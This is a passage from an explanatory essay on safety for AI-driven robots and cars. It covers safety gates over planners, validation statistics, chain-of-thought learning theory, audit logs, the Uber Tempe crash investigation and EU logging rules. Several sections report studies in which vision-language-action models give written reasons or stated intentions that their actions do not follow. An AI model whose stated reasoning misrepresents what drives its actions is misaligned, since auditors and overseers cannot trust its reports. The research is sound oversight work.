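Pick(kettle) could refer to thousands of possible arm movements, and approving the name doesn't make all of them safe. The problem is worse for a vision-language-action model that outputs continuous arm movements, because it may never produce a named action for the gate to check. Qin and colleagues suggest limiting the speed and working area of these models, or adding a planner that calls learned skills by name.

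### Whether blocking actions makes a system less useful

A gate that rejected every plan would satisfy any rule about what the robot must not do, so it also matters how much useful work the gate allows. The best evidence on this comes from agents without bodies. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) studied an airline's customer-service agent, a voice assistant for cars and an assistant for medical records. It found that program code could enforce 74% of their security and safety requirements. Simple checks, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer before cancelling it, were enough for 95% of the enforceable ones.

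When the rules appeared only in the language model's instructions, the agents broke at least one enforceable rule in 20% to 78% of tasks. With the checks in place they broke none, which is true by construction because the same checks defined a violation. The effect on the share of tasks completed is more informative:

| Agent and language model | Rules in instructions only | Rules also enforced by code |
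|---|---|---|
| Airline service, GPT-4o | 36% | 48% |
| Airline service, GPT-5 | 68% | 70% |
| Car assistant, GPT-5 | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 59% | 67% |

Only the gains for the car and medical assistants were statistically significant. The medical gain was no longer significant when Hong and colleagues compared the result with the 64% that the agent achieved using the benchmark's original, more general tools. Completion didn't fall in any of these comparisons, probably because a blocked agent received an error message with an explanation and could try something else, much as SAGE's planner does.

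Robots may benefit less from such checks than software agents do. When software blocks a ticket cancellation, nothing has happened yet and the agent can retry within seconds. A robot may already be halfway across the kitchen with a full kettle when its next action is blocked, and each retry gives the scene more time to change. The rules for a home are also harder to list than those for an airline's booking system. Hong and colleagues could not enforce some requirements that call for common sense, such as judging whether a customer has explicitly asked for compensation. Many household rules seem to require similar judgment, such as whether a child is old enough to be handed a mug of tea.

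### One gate for plans and another for movements

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, argue that a robot needs two gates because it can cause harm in different ways. They use three categories:

- Action safety concerns physical limits, such as avoiding collisions and excessive force.
- Decision safety concerns whether an action is appropriate in its context, such as not putting a soft toy on a hot stove.
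- Human-centred safety concerns whether people find the robot predictable and can trust it to an appropriate degree.

A decision gate screens the plan for problems in the second and third categories. If it rejects the plan, the robot makes a new one or asks the user what they meant. An action gate works on the motor commands many times a second and can slow or redirect a movement.

Software that prevents collisions has no information about why handing someone a knife might be dangerous, and a language model that can identify the danger is too slow to prevent a collision. A plan that was safe when approved can also become unsafe if the robot slips or someone bumps into it. Shakey's touch-sensor reflex was a crude action gate.

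Others argue that developers should train safety into the model that chooses the actions. Training can influence every decision, including the many that no written rule covers. Kim and colleagues accept that training improves typical behaviour, but they object that when the model fails, perhaps because the situation is unlike its training data, nothing outside it can stop the action. Serious accidents are also rare in training data, so the model has few examples of the cases that matter most.

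This is a good argument against relying on training alone, but *Modular Safety Guardrails* is a position paper that relies on examples rather than experiments. Gates also have the weaknesses described above, and how much they add depends on how often a well-trained model still breaks the rules. In the airline test by Hong and colleagues, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 reduced the share of tasks with a violation from 52% to 20%. Better models might reduce it much further. Even at 1%, a household that uses its robot twenty times a day would see about one violation every five days.

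A robot could have both training and gates, but the harder problem is keeping them independent. If the decision gate is a language model trained on much the same data as the planner, both may make the same mistake. To reduce this risk, Kim and colleagues want the gate's monitors to read explicit plans, paths and commands instead of the planner's embeddings, unless the designer has deliberately exposed the embeddings.

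The two gates also have to work together. Kim and colleagues describe a robot carrying a hot pan from the stove to the counter when a child walks towards its path. A decision gate with a fixed rule against hot objects near children would reject the plan, and the robot would stop, still holding the pan. They propose turning the rule into a distance that the action gate can maintain, for example 1 metre for a hot object instead of the 0.3 metres needed to avoid a collision. The robot then slows down, goes around the child and puts the pan down farther away. The decision gate intervenes only if the action gate can't find a movement that keeps the distance.

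## Why named parts can be validated with less data

A gate depends on the record it reads, so engineers need to know how often a line such as near(child, table) is wrong. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016), in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, argued that testing named parts can establish a very low accident rate with far less data than testing the whole system. Both worked at Mobileye, which develops driving technology.

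### Testing the system as a whole

Suppose the kitchen robot's maximum permitted failure rate, ε, is one scalding per million deliveries. A robot that fails at twice that rate causes one accident every 1/(2ε) deliveries on average, or one in 500,000. Testers who watch only 10,000 deliveries will probably see no accident from either this robot or one that meets the limit, so they can't tell the two apart. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conclude that validating a system from the outside takes on the order of 1/ε examples.

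Testers need many deliveries even if the robot never has an accident. A robot with failure rate ε completes N deliveries without an accident with probability (1 − ε)^N, which falls to 5% when N is about 3/ε. The testers would therefore need about three million deliveries without an accident to claim with 95% confidence that the robot meets a limit of one accident per million deliveries. At twenty deliveries a day, this would take one robot 411 years, or a thousand robots five months.

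Cars need much lower failure rates. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) used German traffic figures for 2019 to estimate how many labelled camera frames a direct test of a car's perception would need to show that the car is safer than a human driver. Even their most favourable assumptions, some of which they describe as ad hoc, gave 1.5 trillion frames. Labelling these would cost at least 1.16 trillion euros, about a third of Germany's economic output that year.

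### Multiplying the failure rates of parts

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua avoid this requirement by looking at accidents that happen only when several things go wrong together. In their example, a car hits another vehicle only if that vehicle is in a dangerous position and the detector misses it. Write P(A) for the probability of A, and P(A | B) for the probability of A in the cases where B happens. Then:

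```
P(failure) = P(dangerous position) × P(miss | dangerous position)
```

If 1% of images contain a vehicle in a dangerous position and the detector misses one vehicle in 1,000, it fails on at most one image in 100,000, provided that it misses vehicles in dangerous positions no more often than vehicles in general. This assumption is plausible on the road because close vehicles are easier to detect, and unusual types of vehicle are more likely to be at the side of the road than directly ahead. It is less convincing in a kitchen, where a table can hide half of a small child standing next to it.

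To allow for some dependence, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua define a weaker condition. An event A is c-approximately independent of an event B if:

```
P(A | B) ≤ c × P(A)
```

The failure of part B can multiply the failure rate of part A by at most c, so c = 1 allows no increase and c = 2 allows at most a doubling. If an accident requires T parts to fail together, and the joint failure of the earlier parts multiplies each part's failure rate by at most c, then the accident rate is at most c^T times the product of the individual failure rates.

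The paper's numerical example has three parts that each fail one time in a million, with c = 1.1. The product of the three rates is 10⁻¹⁸, and 1.1³ is 1.331, so the bound is about 1.33 × 10⁻¹⁸ (the paper prints 1.34). The bound is slightly loose because the first part has no earlier failure to depend on, so a factor of 1.1² would be enough.

Engineers don't know the true failure rates of the parts, so the paper also gives a version that starts from test results. If two parts each get through a million examples without a failure, then with 95% confidence each part's failure rate is below about 15 in a million. If c is 1.1, the two parts fail together less than once in 3.8 billion cases. A direct test would need about 11 billion examples without a failure to support the same claim.

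The rates multiply only if each part can prevent the accident by itself. In the earlier calculation with five predicates, one false line was enough to make the record wrong, so adding predicates made a wrong record more likely. Two child detectors improve safety if the robot stops whenever either one reports a child, but the robot will also stop more often when no child is there. If each detector gives a false alarm in 1% of pictures, the pair can give one in up to 2%.

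### When sensors fail together

Suppose a camera and a heat sensor each miss one child in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both miss the same child once in a million cases. But if the heat sensor also misses 5% of the children the camera misses, the joint rate is 0.001 × 0.05, or 5 × 10⁻⁵. That is 50 times the rate under independence, so c is 50. For c to be 1.1, the heat sensor could miss only about 0.11% of the children the camera misses.

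Measuring the overlap would take about three million cases, as many as testing the whole system directly. To show that at most 0.1% of the camera's misses coincide, engineers would need about 3,000 camera misses with no coincidence among them, and the camera misses only one child in 1,000. Gottschalk and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a more general calculation, in which the data needed to prove that the correlation is low enough again grows roughly as 1/ε. The saving therefore comes from assuming that c is small, and engineers need a reason other than this measurement to believe it.

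The size of the saving is very sensitive to the assumption that the parts fail independently. If two parts each fail with probability p, they fail together with probability of about ρp + p², where ρ is the correlation between their failures. This correlation is 0 if the failures are independent and 1 if they always coincide. In the most favourable driving case, using two independent systems reduced the required data from 1.5 trillion frames to 52 million, but a correlation of 0.01 raised it to 37 billion.

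Gottschalk and colleagues also measured the correlation between the errors of pairs of small neural networks. On handwritten letters, it was 0.71 when both networks learned from the same images and about 0.58 when they learned from different ones. On small colour photographs, the corresponding values were about 0.74 and 0.65. Using a different network design made almost no difference. If each network fails with probability p = 0.001 and the correlation is 0.6, a second network would prevent only about 40% of the first one's failures.

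These networks made errors on roughly 10% to 35% of the images, far more than a safety system could accept. Both networks in a pair also saw the same picture. In another experiment, networks that viewed a three-dimensional digit from different directions made errors that were less correlated but still not independent. Gottschalk and colleagues say their results do not carry over directly to a camera, a radar and a lidar (a laser range-finder), which differ much more from one another.

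There are physical reasons to expect such sensors to fail somewhat independently. For example, sunlight can blind a camera while a radar continues to measure distances (*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). But software can freeze or delay the data before the system combines it, and a calibration error can misalign the sensors' measurements while each sensor appears to work correctly. In some scenes, several sensors can also miss the same hazard, such as the child behind a parked car in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017).

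*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) criticises designs that merge camera, radar and lidar into a single channel. If the software needs all three to perceive the world accurately, mud on the camera lens can spoil its whole picture. Multiplying the sensors' failure rates makes sense only if the radar and lidar could detect the danger without the camera.

### Failures that nobody named

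A complete system has to deal with many hazards. Let g₁ to gₖ stand for failures of the parts that protect against each of them, such as hitting another vehicle or a pedestrian. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that if all these parts work at the same time in at least half of cases, then:

```
P(system fails) ≤ 2 × (P(g₁) + ... + P(gₖ))
                  + P(system fails | every named part works)
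```

The factor of 2 comes from dividing by the probability that the earlier parts work, which is at least one half. With ten hazards at one in a billion each, the first line is 2 × 10⁻⁸.

The second line covers every failure that happens while all the named parts work. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe these as cases beyond the designers' control, such as a sudden tyre explosion, and assume their probability is close enough to zero. But the term also includes any design mistake that nobody thought to list. In the kitchen, the robot may detect the child, the kettle and the table correctly and keep a safe distance, but still spill the water because the kettle's cord catches on a chair. This doesn't count as a failure of any named part if none was responsible for the cord. Likewise, on the city street outside the school, a car driving at the speed limit may hit a child although no detector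 failed.

To show from data that this last term is below ε, testers need about 3/ε cases in which every named part worked and the system did not fail. Because the parts work nearly all the time, this takes almost as many cases as testing the whole system, which for the kitchen is again about three million deliveries. If the true rate of unnamed failures is one in 100,000, it is 500 times the 2 × 10⁻⁸ in the example above, so improving the named parts further would barely reduce the system's failure rate.

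A modular robot also needs a whole-system test, because such a test counts a spill whatever caused it. Each accident in the test can reveal a hazard to add to the list. Once engineers have defined reachable(child, cord), they can test its detector separately and perhaps add a second detector. This reduces the last term, but the engineers still don't know how many other hazards they haven't named.

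I think the argument is therefore strongest for a system whose serious hazards are few and well known.

### Training with the intermediate steps shown

The 2016 paper's main result is about validating existing parts, although its title mentions "training". Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say only that training an end-to-end system is likely to take several orders of magnitude more examples than validating it.

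*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) studies training directly. In its setting, an unknown rule reads a string of symbols and adds the next one. A program applies this rule T times, and the last symbol is its answer. A language model works this way when it writes out its reasoning before answering. The training examples show either the whole chain of steps or only the question and the final answer.

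The number of examples needed depends on how varied the candidate rules are. For rules with yes/no outputs, the usual measure is the VC dimension, d, which is the largest number of inputs for which the candidates include a rule for every possible combination of outputs. If the training examples show the steps, the learner only has to consider how each rule behaves at the points along the chains it has seen. Joshi and colleagues proved that the number of examples then grows no faster than d × log T, where T is the number of steps in a chain. Without the steps, each question could lead to as many as 2^T chains, and the number of examples can grow in proportion to d × T. For some sets of rules, no learning method can avoid this linear growth.

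*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) illustrates the difference with a rule that contains a secret sequence of zeros and ones. Given an opening part of the sequence, the rule adds the next digit. Suppose the rule runs for T = 100 steps and the sequence starts with 100 zeros. The final answer to the question "0" is then digit 101 of the sequence, the final answer to "00" is digit 102, and so on, up to a question of 100 zeros. The answers to these hundred questions are unrelated, and each final answer reveals only one of them. But a single chain with its steps shown, starting from the question of 100 zeros, reveals all hundred.

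Hanneke and colleagues proved that when the training examples show the steps, the number needed doesn't have to grow with T if d is finite. They also showed that when the examples show only final answers, the number can grow at almost any rate between constant and linear in T, such as with the square root of T. Their bound for visible steps contained an extra factor that can be exponentially larger than d. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (Li, 2026) removed this factor, but with a computationally impractical method. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser, 2026) achieved the same rate for yes/no symbols with a much simpler method, which trains several predictors on random resamples of the data and takes a majority vote at each step. Twelve predictors are enough for 100 steps and a 5% chance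 that training goes wrong.

### Why the theorems don't transfer directly to robots

The kitchen robot's pipeline uses different functions at different steps, because detecting a child has little in common with translating a request. Joshi and colleagues note that when each step can use a different function, the amount of data needed unavoidably grows in proportion to the number of steps, T. This may not matter much here, since the pipeline has only about five steps.

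A policy that produces thousands of motor commands with one network fits Li's model more closely. But the model allows a picture only as part of the starting context, which stays fixed for the whole chain. A robot receives new camera pictures as it moves, and these contain information that the earlier steps did not produce, such as a child walking into the room.

The theorems also assume that one candidate rule reproduces every training chain without error, and that new cases come from the same distribution as the training examples. Both assumptions can fail in robotics, because sensors are noisy, people disagree about whether a child is "near" a table, and a new kitchen can differ from all the earlier ones. Hanneke and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems also require each question to have a single correct answer, whereas a robot can usually carry a kettle across a room along many acceptable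 paths.

End-to-end learning can also be easier. If the number of candidate rules is finite, Joshi and colleagues' bound grows with the logarithm of that number and doesn't depend on T, even when the examples show only final answers. Hanneke and colleagues constructed an extreme case, with infinite d, in which the learner needs no examples to predict the answer after an even number of steps but can't learn to predict it after an odd number, even if it sees the steps. In a more realistic case, a robot may find it hard to tell whether the shape beside the table is a child or a large dog, although it should stop either way. Training it to name the shape would add a difficult problem that it doesn't need to solve to make the right decision.

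Labeling the intermediate steps also costs money. Gottschalk and colleagues put the time to label a single driving image at 5 to 90 minutes. An end-to-end system can learn from a recording of a human driver without further labels, because the recording already contains the steering commands. But access to the intermediate steps can make learning much easier computationally. Joshi and colleagues found an efficient method that uses the steps to learn one simple family of rules. They also proved that, under a standard computational hardness assumption, no efficient method can learn these rules from final answers alone.

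### Cheaper training, cheaper validation and readability

Showing the steps during training can reduce the data needed without making the system readable. The theorems hold for arbitrary symbols, so they apply equally to chains of codes like x17 that nobody can interpret.

Better training doesn't remove the need for validation data either. For yes/no symbols, Li's bound is proportional to (d + log(1/δ))/ε, where δ is the permitted chance that training goes wrong. The bound no longer depends on T, but it still grows with 1/ε. With d = 1,000 and a permitted error rate of one in a million, it is on the order of a billion examples. The trained system would still need to be tested on new data, because the guarantee holds only if its assumptions do.

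Engineers can validate a system with less data even without a readable description of the scene. For example, two networks could each take in sensor data and output only "stop" or "continue". If engineers had good reason to think that the networks' misses were nearly independent, they could multiply the two miss rates to estimate how often both would miss, without knowing how either network reached its decision. They would only need a clear definition of when "stop" is the right answer. The same argument could in principle apply to a learned gate that judges embeddings.

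A robot can also keep a readable log without either saving in data. If the log doesn't affect how the arm moves, measuring the log's accuracy is little help in estimating how often the robot will scald someone.

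## What auditors can learn from a structured record

*Intent-Governed Loops for Accountable Agentic AI*, Haryanto's position paper on software agents, argues that an auditor should be able to find out on whose authority a system acted and which constraints applied. The kitchen robot's five-line record contains neither, so a log for auditors needs fields for both.

Suppose the robot has spilled hot water close to the child. Its log from just before the accident takes up a little under 300 bytes:

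```
14:02:07.3 perception 4.1  on(kettle, table) 0.97
                           near(child, table) 0.62
14:02:07.4 request: adult  "bring the kettle"
           goal            at(kettle, adult)
14:02:07.5 gate, rules 12  allowed
14:02:07.6 policy 8        Pick(kettle)
```

The numbers after "perception", "rules" and "policy" are software versions, and 0.97 and 0.62 are confidence scores. The robot's vocabulary includes hot(kettle), and its gate enforces the rule about hot kettles and nearby children. The kettle had just boiled, but hot(kettle) is missing from the log.

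### Four audit tasks in the kitchen

The auditor first reconstructs how the system represented the scene. She can see within seconds from the structured record that the software detected the child with modest confidence and recorded nothing about heat. To find out that the record was wrong, she needs other evidence, such as the camera video or the adult's memory of boiling the kettle. If the company stored only the embedding, she needs another model to interpret it before she can reconstruct how the system represented the scene.

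The auditor then uses the record to find the part that failed. The gate applied its rule correctly to the facts it received, and the policy chose an action that served the goal. So the fault lies either in perception or with a designer who gave the robot no reliable way to detect heat. With only the embedding, she could rerun the policy and get the same command, and she could rule out the motors if the arm had carried out that command. But she couldn't tell whether the vision network failed to encode the steam or the policy gave it no weight.

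The auditor can test her explanation by replaying the decision with one fact changed. She adds hot(kettle) to the record and runs the gate again. If the gate now blocks the goal, the missing fact made the difference. The embedding has no entry for heat that she could change, so she would have to paint steam into the camera image and run the vision network again. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, used image-editing tools to build driving scenes for this kind of test. In their example, a car that changes lanes because of a fallen tree should drive straight on once the tree is removed from the image. Such edits can also alter the shadows or the background, which makes it harder to tell what caused a change in behavior. Neither kind of replay shows how the child would have reacted to a different movement.

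Finally, the child's parents may want to contest the company's account. They can understand the line near(child, table) and object that the robot moved a kettle past a child without establishing whether it was hot. They would have to hire an expert to dispute the embedding, and the expert would need a copy of the company's network. However, the readable log also reduces the family's privacy, because it is a searchable record of who stood where in their kitchen.

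Some facts an auditor needs, such as whether an action was permitted, don't appear in a robot's camera images. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiedGovBench*, propose scoring robots on the completeness of their logs, among other things. In their worked example, a kitchen robot can't find the mug it is supposed to fetch. One version of the robot opens a cabinet without asking for the required supervisor's approval. Another asks, receives approval after 1.2 seconds and opens it. Both deliver the mug and get full marks for the task. But the first robot's log scores 0.6 for completeness because it has no entry on whether the action was permitted, while the second's scores 1.0. These scores illustrate the method and don't come from an experiment.

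### Storing and replaying the two records

At ten frames a second, storing the 524,288-byte embedding takes about 19 gigabytes an hour. Storing a 300-byte record takes about 11 megabytes, roughly 1,750 times less. For a robot that works two hours a day, a year of embeddings takes nearly 14 terabytes and a year of records about 8 gigabytes. The readable records could take even less space if the software stored only the lines that change.

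A manufacturer could also keep the embeddings in a rolling buffer and save them only when something goes wrong. The last thirty seconds would take up about 157 megabytes. This works for a collision that the robot detects, but hot water on a child's arm may not trigger any of its sensors.

The stored embedding does have the advantage of letting an auditor replay the policy's decision exactly, because a trained network with fixed weights gives the same output for the same input. The auditor needs the right version of the policy and everything else it received, such as the instruction, the joint positions and any memory of earlier frames. If the policy picks its actions partly at random, the auditor also needs the random seed. The supporting software matters too, because it can change the order in which a computer adds the terms of a long sum, which can change how the result is rounded. Trinh,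 Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, found that repeated runs of a simulated robot were identical to the last byte. But their rebuilt software environment did not match the stored reference, and one of their measured effects changed from 19.3 to 20.8 percentage points.

Replaying a vision network's recorded outputs reproduces a mistake exactly but doesn't explain it. It also works only with the old policy or one trained on the same vision network, because a different network will generally encode images differently. Recorded camera images are more flexible because engineers can run any later version of the perception software on them. Ordinary video compression saves space but changes the pixels slightly, so a replay from compressed video is only approximate.

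### The Tempe investigation

Investigators had a readable log after a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. The driving system had logged a class and a predicted path for each object it detected. For the woman, it logged the following:

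| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between stationary and the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's way |
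| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The sensors had therefore detected her more than five seconds before the impact, and the failure was in what the software did next. It never classed her as a pedestrian. Whenever her class changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it had no movement to extrapolate from and usually predicted she would stay where she was. When her class stayed the same for a moment, the software treated her as travelling along the lane, as a car or a bicycle would. The table doesn't contain these rules, so the investigators also needed an account of how the software worked.

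The software identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then withheld braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it was worried about false alarms. By then, avoiding the crash would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed. The software was not designed to brake hard just to make a crash less severe, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

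The log is detailed enough to estimate roughly what a better prediction could have achieved. When the software first classed the woman as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before the impact, the car was travelling at 44.6 miles per hour and was about 50 metres from the point of impact. Uber limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and limited how quickly it could build up. Within both limits, and ignoring any delay in the brakes, the car could have stopped in about 42 metres. Predicting at that moment that she would cross the road might therefore have been enough to save her.

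NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes a fuller replay, in which Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. This version kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed. Uber reported that it classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. The new software contained several other changes, so the result doesn't show how much the better tracking contributed. The replay also required the sensor data, because a list of object classes can't show what a new perception system would have detected.

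The investigators relied heavily on Uber, which supplied a summary of the data and a playback of the sensor output. They could check Uber's data on the car's speed and movements against Volvo's recorders, and the two matched. They had no such check on the object classes. Volvo's collision-avoidance system might have provided one, but it was inactive whenever Uber's system was driving and recorded nothing about its own operation.

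NTSB based much of what it concluded on evidence outside the object log. Video and phone records showed that the operator, whose job was to take over in an emergency, had been streaming a television show. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down at the centre console. NTSB also criticised Uber for cutting the number of operators in the car from two to one and for disabling Volvo's automatic braking without fully replacing it. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming perfect sensors. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the speed at impact to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three.

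The log did not prevent the crash. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and a search of earlier logs for objects whose classification kept changing might have exposed the problem. Uber was also able to review its operators' behavior but rarely did. A log can help prevent an accident only if someone reads it in time or a gate uses it to block an action.

### Whether the recorded reason influenced the action

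The Uber car's planning software used the predicted path as an input, so investigators could treat that path as a cause of what the car did. A robot can also produce an explanation that doesn't give the real cause of its action. For example, the kitchen robot might write "moving slowly because a child is near" when it is moving slowly because the light is dim. This explanation fits the scene and the action, but it is not faithful, because the robot would have moved slowly without the child there.

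A classical planner such as STRIPS has to use the recorded goal because it has no other source for it, so changing at(kettle, adult) to at(kettle, sink) changes the plan. A neural policy that also receives the camera embedding and the spoken request may be able to choose an action without using the recorded goal.

The test is to change the recorded goal or reason, leave everything else alone and see whether the action changes to match. Foutter and colleagues give a formal version, which in simplified notation looks at:

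```
P(action | observation, do(reason = r'))
```

The "do" means that the experimenter sets the reason to r' instead of letting the model write its own. If a driving model writes "keep lane" and the experimenter replaces this with "turn right", a faithful model must turn right, even if the camera image would otherwise have led it to stay in its lane.

In the strictest version of a structured intermediate representation, the action depends on the observation only through the written reasoning. This is too strict for most robot arms, because a policy needs the image to place the arm's fingers on a handle. A more practical requirement is that the goal determines which object the arm goes to, while the image can still determine how it gets there.

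Foutter and colleagues also prove that a faithful model's reasoning must be consistent with the scene and the action, but that reasoning can be consistent with both without being faithful. Reviewers therefore can't conclude from sensible explanations, however many they read, that the model used that reasoning to reach its decisions. In 200 driving scenes, Foutter and colleagues compared two training stages of Alpamayo, a family of Nvidia driving models that write a short rationale before they output a path. An annotator judged whether the rationales differed and whether they fitted the scene. The later stage often predicted better paths even when its reasoning was no better or was worse. This suggests that the reasoning and the path are only loosely connected, but testing the connection directly requires an intervention.

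### Tests on robot arms

Trinh and colleagues ran such a test on DeepThinkVLA, a vision-language-action model that writes a few sentences before every ten steps of movement. They used ten simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark that all take place in the same scene, so the camera image alone doesn't reveal which task the robot should do. Their software replaced the names of objects in the instruction, in the reasoning or in both. For example, "turn on the stove" could become "turn on the cream cheese box". Each row of the table covers 600 attempts:

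| Instruction | Reasoning | Success at the original task |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The model's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | Wrong object names | 76.5% |
| Wrong object names | Written from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong object names | Correct | 59.3% |

In the last two rows, the robot received the same wrong instruction, and correct reasoning raised its success by 47.8 percentage points. The model's actions therefore depended on the content of the reasoning, but only partly. Before the experiment, Trinh and colleagues had predicted that correct reasoning would bring the robot to within 5 to 15 points of its normal performance. It remained 38 points below that level.

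Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the same model in *When Reasoning Helps Action* and found that its success depended much less on its reasoning. They used LIBERO-Plus, which adds changes such as different lighting and distracting objects, and kept the instruction correct. Over the same 100 attempts, the robot succeeded 86% of the time with its own reasoning, 89% with corrected reasoning, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no reasoning. It also succeeded 91% of the time when they reversed the stated action, for example by changing "grasp" to "release". None of these differences was statistically significant, though the test could have missed an effect of up to about 10 percentage points.

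Editing the text still changed 19% to 27% of the gripper commands, but not in the direction specified in the new text. An auditor should therefore check whether the action changes to match the new reason, not only whether it changes.

Karnik and colleagues also compared the model's stated intentions with its gripper's movement over the next ten steps. When the model wrote that it would grasp or release something, the gripper moved in the stated direction 9.0% of the time, moved the opposite way 14.9% of the time and hardly moved the rest of the time. Some of these statements may describe a grasp that was still several moves away, in which case the 9.0% figure understates how often the gripper did what the model wrote. Such a delay explains the opposite movements less well. After the model wrote that it would release something, the gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened.

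The two studies can be reconciled. A robot given a correct instruction can take its goal from the instruction and largely ignore the reasoning. Trinh and colleagues found that wrong object names in the reasoning lowered performance by about 20 points on tasks where only language reveals the goal, but by 3 to 6 points on LIBERO's other three groups of tasks. Karnik and colleagues probably could not have detected an effect of 3 to 6 points with their test. The model's reasoning can therefore influence its actions without being necessary for them.

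Other models may depend much more on their reasoning. Trinh and colleagues cite an earlier test of the GraspVLA model in which the reasoning and the instruction described different tasks. The robot completed the task in the reasoning 94% of the time and never completed the one in the instruction.

### Tests on driving models

For driving, Karnik and colleagues used Alpamayo 1.5. In one scene, the model generated reasoning for accelerating because the light for traffic going straight was green, although the car was about to turn left and the left-turn arrow was yellow. When they replaced this with reasoning that called for a stop, the model predicted a path in which the car slowed towards a stop.

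A separate network, trained to estimate whether a half-written rationale would turn out to be correct, then steered the model's choice of words. An AI judge rated 90.0% of the steered rationales correct, compared with 75.9% without steering. In 300 difficult simulated clips, the share with a collision fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. Only the text had changed, so this is good evidence that the reasoning influenced the driving. Across all 888 clips, the share fell from 16.2% to 15.3%, which was not statistically significant.

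Karnik and colleagues selected the difficult clips by how far the unsteered model had strayed from the reference path, so a second run could look better on those clips by luck. But when they let the model write four complete rationales and used the best one, the collision rate on the same clips did not change, so luck is probably not the whole explanation.

The evidence on individual braking statements is weaker. Steering increased the number of these statements from 2,701 to 6,066, and the total speed reduction that followed them from 8.4 to 24.0 metres per second. Taken literally, these totals give an average reduction with steering of about 4 millimetres per second per statement, which is too small for a passenger to notice.

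*CausalDriveBench* (2026) reported a different result with the same model, Alpamayo 1.5. When researchers replaced the model's reasoning with rationales that called for incompatible manoeuvres, the predicted path stayed the same. They tried this in only one scene, so the test shows that the path can fail to follow the reasoning, but not how often this happens.

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) uses two kinds of edit. One changes the meaning of the written reasoning to check whether the car's path changes. The other removes an important object from the camera image to check whether both the reasoning and the path change. The image edit can catch a failure that the text edit would miss. If removing a pedestrian changes the car's path but not its stated reason, the pedestrian affected the driving but was missing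 from the written reasoning.

Training can strengthen the connection between a model's reasoning and its actions to some extent. Foutter and colleagues rewarded a driving model for reasoning that fit the scene, was consistent from step to step, and matched the model's action. On edited images of unusual scenes, the resulting model was 1.6 times as responsive to the edits as a leading existing model.

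For the kitchen robot, an auditor could take 100 stored moments, change the goal from at(kettle, adult) to at(mug, adult), and count how often the arm goes to the mug. The auditor would keep the stored embeddings fixed so that the policy's view of the scene stays the same. If the arm goes to the mug 95 times, the logged goal is strong evidence of what the robot was trying to do. If it does so only 15 times, the goal has little effect on the arm's movement and is weak evidence of what the robot was trying to do.

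### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act and its Machinery Regulation both require some logging, but neither requires symbolic representations.

Article 12 of the AI Act requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify dangerous situations and substantial modifications, and events that help the provider and the organisation using the system to monitor it. Both must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law had postponed the high-risk duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The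 Act leaves cars largely to separate vehicle-approval rules, so Article 12 doesn't apply directly to self-driving cars.

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. If a machine's control system can change its own behaviour and work with some autonomy, the Regulation requires the recording of data on safety-related decisions made by its safety software. Manufacturers must make it possible to keep these data for one year, and a log of interventions and safety-software versions for five. These records are meant to help the manufacturer show an authority that the machine complies, so the Regulation doesn't give a robot's users a right to see them. Whether the Machinery Regulation or the AI Act governs a particular robot's logs depends on how the AI Act classes its software and which product rules cover the robot.

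A file of timestamped embeddings might satisfy the wording about recording data, but it would be an awkward way to comply. Article 13 of the AI Act requires the instructions for a high-risk system to explain, where relevant, how its users can collect, store and interpret the logs. A manufacturer can explain an entry such as "gate blocked goal: child within one metre" far more easily than an array of numbers. However, a learned classifier that outputs only "unsafe" could also produce a timestamped event. Neither law requires a manufacturer to show that a logged reason influenced the action, so a log of stated intentions could comply even if the robot rarely acts on them.

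## What a fixed vocabulary leaves out and what that costs

The kitchen robot's five-line record is identical whether the kettle is cold or has just boiled, so a policy that chose its carrying speed from this record alone would carry both at the same speed. Even if the camera image showed steam, no later part of the system could recover this from the text.

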